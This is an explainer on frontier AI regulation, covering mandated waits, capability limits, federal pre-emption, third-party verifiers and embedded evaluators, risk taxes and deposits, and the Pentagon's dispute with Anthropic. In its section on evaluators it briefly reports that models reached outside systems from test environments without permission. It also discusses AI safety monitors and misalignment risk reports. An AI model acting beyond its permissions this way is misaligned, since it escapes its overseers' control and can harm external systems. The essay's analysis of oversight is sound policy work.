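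*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait for every incremental improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The group estimates that Anthropic's delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of its research continues. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on one group's model of how AI speeds up research.

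Häggström, who regards the whole race as extraordinarily dangerous, calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous abilities, the six waits would total only 84 days, which is a very short safety margin. The offer is more useful as an experiment, because the company can learn whether staff keep to the rule and what it costs before any legislature writes a longer wait into law.

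### Limits that rise with safeguards

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

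For a shared measure of progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Perplexity measures a model's general skill at predicting text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. The test costs little to run, and its results are hard to dispute if all developers use the same text and none has trained on it. But two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they do with tools, and a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model better at hacking without improving its perplexity. If a limit depended on the score, companies would also have a reason to make their models score badly, so a regulator would need to test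 dangerous abilities directly too.

OpenAI's proposal does not yet meet the conditions for a rule that would protect careful developers. Constantin points out that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed and what would happen to those that didn't. The proposal therefore gives no value for q or P in the inequality.

Amodei's plan specifies who would do the checking and gives the government the power to block. Like OpenAI's plan, it faces the difficulty of deciding when safeguards are good enough. The AI Futures Project supports the blocking power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. It would rather cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can grade a safety argument. However, a cap would also hold back harmless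 research, and developers might find ways to get more out of each chip.

### Is slowing down at home enough?

The AI Futures Project's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time it would take to make the risks very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can do it, and his essay mentions international coordination only sparingly. The group thinks it would require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would have American companies resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

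LawAI argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that if America paused and China did not, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and eventually overtake them, and the danger from a rogue AI would then come from Chinese models. Amodei's answer in his September essay includes limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Those measures could lengthen America's lead, and so the time a domestic rule can provide before Chinese models catch up.

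How much this matters depends on how long the safety work takes. Amodei estimates that American developers lead by about six to 12 months. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up about two months of that lead by the time AI automates its own research, and perhaps five by the later milestone. A domestic rule can provide enough time if the next models need only a few extra months of work to be safe, but not if the work takes ten years, however well Congress writes the rule. Nobody has shown how long the work will take, and the AI Futures Project's case for an agreement with China is strongest if one takes that uncertainty seriously.

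Regulators can reach foreign developers more easily through rules on their products. The EU's duties apply to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a Chinese company that wants European customers has to comply. Regulators have much less power over a foreign model that anyone can download.

### Small companies and open models

Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. The $4 million of paperwork would take 0.01% of a large developer's revenue, 0.8% for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 40% for one with $10 million. California and New York address this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the $500 million threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

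Revenue, however, is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and use it only for its own research. Because it had no revenue, it would face only the lighter duties, although it would still have to report serious incidents. The computing threshold also becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A threshold based on tested abilities would track danger more closely, but a small company would have to pay for tests to find out whether the law covered it.

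A law requiring every developer to monitor use would in effect ban the open release of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't close an account, read a log or recall the copies. Such a law would also prevent much of the research and low-cost competition that open models make possible.

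The alternative is to impose the duties before release. Developers can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data and test whether the model has dangerous abilities, including after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. The EU partly follows this approach. It exempts free and open models from some paperwork, but those that pose a systemic risk must still meet the safety duties. If a model could guide a novice through making a virus, there may be no safe way to release it openly, and a rule that prevented its open release would be working as intended.

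### Do the leaders want rules against their rivals?

When market leaders ask for regulation, critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has drawn this accusation. The suspicion is reasonable, and the best way to test it is to check which companies each rule would burden.

Anthropic backed SB 53 while trade groups opposed it. But the company already published a safety framework, so backing the bill required little change and is weak evidence of whether it was sincere. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leaders and leaves a company two generations behind free to catch up. Keeping full liability, which Amodei also wants, exposes the companies with the most money to lose.

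A capability limit could help or hurt the leading developers. It would let followers close the gap while the leaders waited at the threshold, but it would also stop a newcomer with a better idea from overtaking them. If passing the threshold required a long and expensive safety case, only a company with a large safety staff could write one. A regulator could reduce large companies' advantage by publishing example safety cases and sharing test equipment.

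The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI proposed in June gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how anyone would measure danger, define thresholds or choose assessors. A company that wanted only relief from state laws would write much the same document, but so might one that had found the scientific questions harder than the legal one.

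### Agreements between rivals

Developers could agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law makes that risky. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products looks like a cartel, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition was dangerous.

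European law can also treat a limit on technical progress as an offence. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to do more testing would have a better defence, because the carmakers had agreed to do less for public health, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to try it.

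Anthropic's 14-day trial avoids the antitrust problem because the company decided on it alone. A law imposing the same wait on everyone would also avoid it, since companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with rivals. Companies can lawfully lobby together for such a law. Congress could also create an antitrust exemption for agreements that a public agency supervises. The exemption should cover safety measures and waiting periods but not prices, or customers might pay for a cartel that had nothing to do with safety.

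### Federal law and the states

In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject (pre-emption). In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress is the larger threat to the states. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June. On 23 July its sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

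There is a good argument for one national rule. According to an article in Lawfare, developers don't train a separate model for each state, so a state that regulates training changes the product for the whole country. State laws could also contradict one another if, for example, one required developers to keep conversations for two years and another required them to delete everything after 30 days.

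So far this mostly hasn't happened, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. The Lawfare argument also supports state rules. Since every major developer wants to do business in California, that state can set a minimum for nearly all of them while Congress is still debating. But states may not stay aligned. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits and possible limits on developers' computing, which would go well beyond SB 53.

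In a passage Lotz quotes, Amodei argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state law on frontier safety only for the specific matters that federal law already covers, but sees more room for an override on subjects such as content labels and deepfakes. A three-year override would be long for this industry, given that ChatGPT was six months old three years before the House draft appeared.

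Liccardo, a member of Congress from California, has proposed protecting AI models from liability under state law if they meet the industry's best practices. A centre in the Commerce Department would identify those practices for each kind of risk, and a model that met them would be protected for that risk. The centre would raise its standard as the best developers improved. This gives a company a reason to keep up with its most careful rival, but a developer that doesn't fear state lawsuits could ignore the standard, so it would work badly as a common minimum.

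*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that national security risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control may belong with the federal government. It would let states keep their full powers until Congress has passed a strong law and put it into effect. The wait for the law to take effect matters because an agency may need a year or more to hire staff and develop tests. If the law overrode state rules as soon as the president signed it, a careless developer could undercut its rivals during that time without breaking any law on frontier safety.

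## Who should check the safeguards, and who should pay the checker?

A shared rule protects careful developers only if someone can tell who follows it. Suppose two developers each promise that their monitoring stops 95% of dangerous requests. One has tested this thoroughly, while the other's engineers know that theirs stops only 60%. Both developers' chatbots refuse an obvious request for a bomb recipe, so customers and regulators see no difference, and the second developer has saved the cost of a better system.

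A careful developer can't easily prove its case by publishing everything it knows. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Someone therefore has to examine the evidence on the public's behalf. That checker needs access to the developer's systems, the skill to understand them, the speed to keep up with new models, and independence from the developer.

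### Four kinds of checker

A developer that checks itself has complete access and plenty of skill, but it has a stake in the answer. METR examined one such self-assessment, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On close questions like this, a company can lean towards the convenient answer without anyone lying.

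Governments can do the testing themselves. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and some may know weapons secrets that no private company is allowed to hold. But they have to compete with AI companies for staff, and their priorities can change with the politicians in charge.

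They can also be secretive. In June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. The officials met the deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even the largest developers had not seen the details before a White House briefing that week. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. A company can hardly prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen, and customers can't tell what a pass means.

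The other two options are private verifiers that a government approves and evaluators who work inside the developer.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | High | Fast | None |
| Government testers | What the developer agrees to, unless a law requires more | High on weapons; recruitment is hard elsewhere | Often slow | Good, apart from political pressure |
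| Approved private verifiers | What the approval rules require | Varies | Fast if there are enough of them | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | High, but few people have it | Fast, because they work alongside the staff | Weak if the developer can send them away |

### Verifiers that compete for customers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, approved by government, that certifies whether a developer meets safety standards. In the usual proposal, the state sets the safety outcomes and licenses several IVOs, which compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield, who has studied cooperation between AI developers, calls one version "regulatory markets". Dean Ball supports another version, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue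 that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and that private verifiers can update their tests much faster than legislatures can update laws.

Connecticut has gone furthest. A law it passed in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO's certificate will help a company in court but won't completely shield it from liability. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. California's SB 813 would have let certified developers earn a shield against lawsuits, but it failed this session. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

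This account of the laws comes from *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an article in AI Frontiers by LawAI, a legal research institute. The article also raises a serious objection. Under these plans, developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that certify them. Suppose a strict IVO would require a developer to spend $50 million on better monitoring, while a lenient one would pass its present system. If both charge $2 million, the developer saves $50 million by choosing the lenient one. The strict IVO loses a customer, which gives other IVOs a reason to be lenient.

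The state can withdraw a lenient IVO's licence only if it notices the leniency. That may be difficult, since the state created IVOs partly because it found these systems hard to judge. The temptation to be lenient also grows with the value of the certificate. A full shield from lawsuits would make even an undeserved certificate very valuable, so Connecticut's more limited help in court seems safer.

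LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An IVO that overlooks a flaw still collects its fee. But if the flaw adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $5 billion claim, overlooking it costs an insurer $50 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has a good reason to hire strict testers. Somebody else would still have to look for flaws that could cause disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

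### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help.

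Over two years, the researchers studied 473 plants, randomly placing about half in the new system and leaving the rest in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a sample of the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

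Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, more than half of the plants they passed were over it too, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

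The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Both may have depended on the repeat measurements, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could otherwise have invented readings instead of taking them.

An AI verifier very probably has the same conflict of interest as a pollution auditor, because a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its customer. The remedy is harder to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit for smoke, so a second engineer could check an audit by measuring the same chimney. But two honest teams could spend a month trying to break the same AI classifier and reach different results because one thought of a better attack. If a regulator punished every disagreement, evaluators would learn to copy one another's methods.

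Random assignment also works better when there are many similar auditors. A specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in hacking, and an evaluator who has spent six months learning a developer's systems is more useful than a newcomer. A public body could still choose the evaluators and rotate them every few years. Central payment would be easier to copy because it requires only a way to collect the money, and New York's law already charges frontier developers fees for oversight.

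### Why paying for catches can backfire

A government with a central fund still has to decide what to reward. Bova and colleagues (2024) show in *Both eyes open* how a seemingly sensible reward, paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch, can destroy the market for good audits.

In their model, each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. A good auditor catches some unsafe companies, while a poor one catches none. Without government support, good auditing costs more than it earns. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones, but companies can. Some companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

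Suppose a good audit costs $1 million more than a poor one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, and the government pays the auditor $4 million for each catch. When companies are careless, a good audit earns an average of $2.4 million in rewards, or $1.4 million after the extra cost. But once companies learn to behave safely when a good auditor arrives, the auditor catches no one and loses the extra $1 million, even though it prevented the harm. It then cuts its costs, and the companies become careless again.

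Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors every time, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. They call these payments vigilant incentives. In the example, the good auditor now receives $4 million for auditing a safe company and keeps $3 million after the extra cost. A poor auditor's customers are unsafe, and if the government discovers half of those misses, the poor auditor earns only $2 million on average. In general, good auditing pays better when

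g × d > c

where g is the payment, d is the chance that the government discovers a miss and c is the extra cost of a good audit. With these numbers, d must be more than 25%.

The government therefore can't leave all the checking to auditors. It needs its own testers to recheck a sample of the auditors' work, much as engineers repeated the measurements in Gujarat. Incident reports would also help it find problems the auditors missed, though by then the harm may already have happened.

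In the model, rewarding auditors can also slow companies for little benefit if the danger is low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time. Bova and colleagues find that private auditors generally balance these risks better than direct regulation when the government is uncertain about the danger. But the main version of their model has 50 AI companies, and the benefits weaken when about ten dominate the market. There are fewer frontier developers than that, so the direction of the result is more useful here than its size.

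### Evaluators inside the company

An outside verifier usually tests a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Such tests also miss problems in the company's procedures, such as a monitor that doesn't cover every internal use of a model. Apollo sells evaluation services, but the argument is sound.

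In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access as embedded evaluators, following its pledge in September. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

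The first large assessment shows both the value and the limits of this access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work as equal to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with some fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

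By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let it veto the whole review. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Evaluators who see more have more to keep secret, so readers get a better-informed judgement but a smaller share of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could partly make up for this by giving the full version of a review to a government body that can keep secrets.

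OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the partners but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The rule on information from employees seems especially restrictive, because staff often know about problems that are never written down.

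September's joint plan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, asks less of the industry. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies should have four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work;
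- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is only morally binding, so a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes and answer only to its own board. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord's most useful effect may be to embarrass companies that have no outside auditor.

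### Independence takes more than separate funding

METR has tried hard to avoid the financial conflict that corrupted the Gujarat auditors. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. It does accept large amounts of free computing power from the companies, which it uses for evaluations and other research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this isn't enough. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. METR is also small. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR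 whenever it likes.

The point about dismissal is the strongest, because evaluators depend on companies for access as much as pollution auditors depend on them for fees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise, including an option for a company to leave silently. If a company is missing from such a report, readers can't tell whether it was never asked or left because it disliked the findings.

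A law could remove much of that pressure by guaranteeing evaluators a fixed term that the developer can't cut short. A public body would choose them, pay them from fees on developers and have other testers repeat some of their work. It would also need the power to act on what they found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

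Without public money, AI companies may shape the evaluation profession. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year together. That money could train many badly needed evaluators. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want reassuring results.

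### Secrets, security and queues

A company that admits evaluators risks exposing its trade secrets. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a careless remark about a training method could help a rival catch up. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A regulator could also require evaluators who have seen one developer's plans to wait before taking a job with another.

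Evaluators can also create security problems. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached outside systems from test environments without permission. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, notes that incidents occurred on a partner's infrastructure and that Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its models to follow security rules too. Embedded evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's machines, though the developer can then watch what they do.

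Skilled evaluators are also scarce. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, too few to send six people to each of five developers even if it stopped all its other research.

A shortage of checkers matters most when a developer must wait for approval before releasing a model. Suppose one team takes four weeks to check each model, and finished models arrive at random, one every five weeks on average. Although the team is idle a fifth of the time, models sometimes arrive close together, and the average model waits eight weeks before its check begins. With a second team, the average wait falls to about three days.

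If a week's delay costs society $200 million, as in the earlier example, the second team saves about $1.5 billion per model. It would cost only a few million dollars a year, but each team would be idle 60% of the time. A verifier paid per certificate would be reluctant to keep so many people waiting for work. A central fund could pay for them, as a city pays for firefighters, and they could repeat other teams' tests between releases.

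## Can taxes, subsidies and public purchasing pay for protection?

A tax on AI developers could finance a public fund for evaluators. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes taxes that raise money for regulators. Such a tax wouldn't have to be large. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of a developer that takes in $40 billion a year would raise $40 million, enough to pay 100 evaluators $400,000 each.

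That levy would not make the developer itself more careful, because the developer would owe the same amount however dangerous its models were. To change the developer's behaviour, a government would have to tax the danger its models pose. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who developed the idea in 1920.

### A tax equal to the expected harm

In the earlier example, an accident would cost the developer $10 billion and other people $90 billion. The developer spent $23 million a year on safety, while society would want it to spend $46 million.

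Suppose the government now charges the developer a yearly tax of $90 billion multiplied by the chance of an accident. The tax is $90 million at the lower safety budget, where the chance is 0.1%, and $9 million at the higher one, where it is 0.01%. Spending the extra $23 million on safety saves the developer $81 million in tax and another $9 million in its own expected losses, so it spends the money. The government doesn't have to choose the safeguards or wait for an accident, and the developer never faces a bill for the full $90 billion.

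But the regulator has to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.01%, and no existing test can distinguish the two. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the tax on the same model could be anything from $9 million to $900 million.

The regulator could also misjudge the size of the harm. If it thought an accident would cost other people only $9 billion, the developer would spend $29 million on safety, and safety spending plus expected harm would come to $82 million a year instead of the lowest possible $56 million. If it thought the figure was $900 billion, the developer would spend $68 million and the total would be $69 million. Overestimating the harm tenfold therefore costs less here than underestimating it tenfold, unless the tax stops the developer from releasing a useful model.

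A regulator could tax something easier to measure, such as computing power, but then a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as one with none. The regulator could also list safeguards and reduce the tax for each one that outside testers had verified. That would encourage developers to adopt the listed safeguards, but not to invent better ones.

Risk taxes suit frequent harms better than rare disasters. If testers found that a chatbot complied with 2% of requests for scam messages, the regulator could base the tax on that rate and lower the tax when the rate fell.

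### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Developers may also believe that their products are safer than the regulator thinks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine how a tax works in that case. In their model, a developer can release a product to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of users first. The trial may reveal how much harm the product does, and the developer can then release it fully or withdraw it.

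Suppose a product is worth $40 to each user. The regulator expects each user's copy to do $60 of harm to other people, while the developer expects $20. If the developer is taxed for the harm only after it happens, it expects to make $20 per user and releases the product. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $20 per user. The tax would work if both expected the same harm.

Charging $60 in advance would prevent the full release, but it would not produce a trial of the right size. A trial can be worthwhile even when the expected harm to its users and others exceeds the benefit, because it may show that the product is safe enough to sell widely. In the model, the chance that a trial gives an answer is

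(m/K)^α

where m is the number of people in the trial, K is the number needed for a certain answer, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of K has an even chance of giving an answer. An optimistic developer expects good news and so wants a bigger trial. With the same α, a developer that expects a later release to bring twice the benefit the regulator expects would choose a trial four times as large as the regulator wants, up to the maximum of K.

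The regulator could correct this by charging optimistic developers more. But it can't observe what a developer believes, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would make some trials too large and others too small. A cap on the number of users avoids the problem, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the cap. Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore recommend a capped trial, after which the regulator uses the results to approve or refuse a full release.

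They also consider limited liability by assuming that the tax can't exceed the company's revenue. A tax on past harm then fails even if the developer and regulator agree about the risk, since the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can pay. A tax charged in advance leads to the right decision about full release but still the wrong size of trial. The cap and approval work as before.

However, the case for approval depends on the regulator's judgement. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so it can't be used to measure the harm done when an overly pessimistic regulator keeps useful products off the market. It also has only one developer, so it leaves out races between rivals. A trial with ordinary users would reveal little about a rare catastrophe.

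The paper's recommendation also changed between versions. The first version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that neither testing nor approval was enough and favoured mandatory testing combined with liability. The objection to taxes is probably more reliable than either version's remedy. But that objection is weaker when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little about the risk. In that case, the 2026 version finds that charging for actual harm works well.

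### A deposit before release

A government could also require a deposit before a developer releases a model and return it with interest if no harm occurs within, say, five years. The regulator would not need to estimate the chance of harm, and the government would already have the money if the company went bankrupt. American coal companies provide a similar guarantee before they dig, to cover the cost of restoring the land.

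But harm from AI is harder to check than whether a company has restored a hillside. It may take longer than five years to appear, or investigators may never trace it to a particular model. A developer with $1 billion on deposit would also have a strong reason to hide an incident until it got the money back.

Deposits are hardest on smaller firms. If the government pays 4% interest, a $1 billion deposit costs $10 million a year for a large developer that can borrow at 5%. A start-up whose investors expect a 20% return gives up $160 million a year, and one with $200 million in the bank can't pay the deposit. Lowering the deposit for every small firm would be risky, because these firms are the least able to pay damages. It would be better to base the deposit on a model's tested abilities and let a bank or insurer guarantee it for a fee. The guarantor would then have its own reason to inspect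 the developer.

### Subsidies for safeguards and for research

Subsidies avoid putting the cost on developers, but governments can easily waste them. Suppose five developers are each considering a monitoring system that costs $200 million a year, and the government offers to pay half. If four of them would have bought the system anyway, the government spends $500 million a year to persuade one company to buy a $200 million system. Officials can't easily tell which companies need the money, because all of them have a reason to say they do. A subsidy can also achieve nothing if it pays a model's supplier for safety training that the firms using the model would otherwise have done.

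Funding research that makes safeguards cheaper is less likely to pay for something companies would have done anyway. In the earlier example, a discovery that made protection ten times cheaper would save the developer about $27 million a year in safety spending and expected losses, and would save society about $108 million. If five such developers used the discovery, society would save about $540 million a year. A developer that paid for the research by itself would receive about a twentieth of that benefit, so it would turn down many projects that were worth funding for society.

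Companies fund research that lowers their own costs, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Public money would probably achieve more if spent on reducing harms to other people, such as wrongful refusals and lost privacy, and on tools that downstream firms can use without access to a model's internal numbers. Governments should require the researchers they fund to publish their results where it is safe, or the benefit may stay with one company.

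Existing public programmes are small. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a research programme on mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. That is roughly $80 million in total, about a fifth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation each year. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years.

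More money would not produce results immediately, because there are few experienced safety researchers. If a grant only moves a researcher from one safety team to another, it adds little.

### The state as a customer

Governments buy a lot of software, and they can choose to buy it only from careful developers. If a contract would earn a developer $20 million in profit a year, it would spend up to that much each year on the safeguards required to win it. A developer that doesn't want to meet the conditions can decline the contract.

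Purchasing conditions already reward good security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic was cleared to support secret defence projects after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, its model Claude also received the government's highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work.

These conditions protect the buyer, but not necessarily anyone else. The US defence department uses a separate version of Anthropic's Claude, called Claude Gov. Its monitoring system gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. A supplier could similarly build a very safe version for one government agency and leave its public chatbot unchanged. If a government wants its purchases to protect the public, it has to ask for safeguards on the products the public uses.

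A government may also want fewer safeguards for its own work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Making an exception for disease experts was sensible, but the defence department later asked for a much broader one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

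In July 2025, the defence department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

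These two bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, still ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. This was also a purchasing condition, but it required suppliers to give up a safeguard.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

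The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. The government had much more influence over Anthropic through other companies' purchases than through its own.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risks. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a national security system. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

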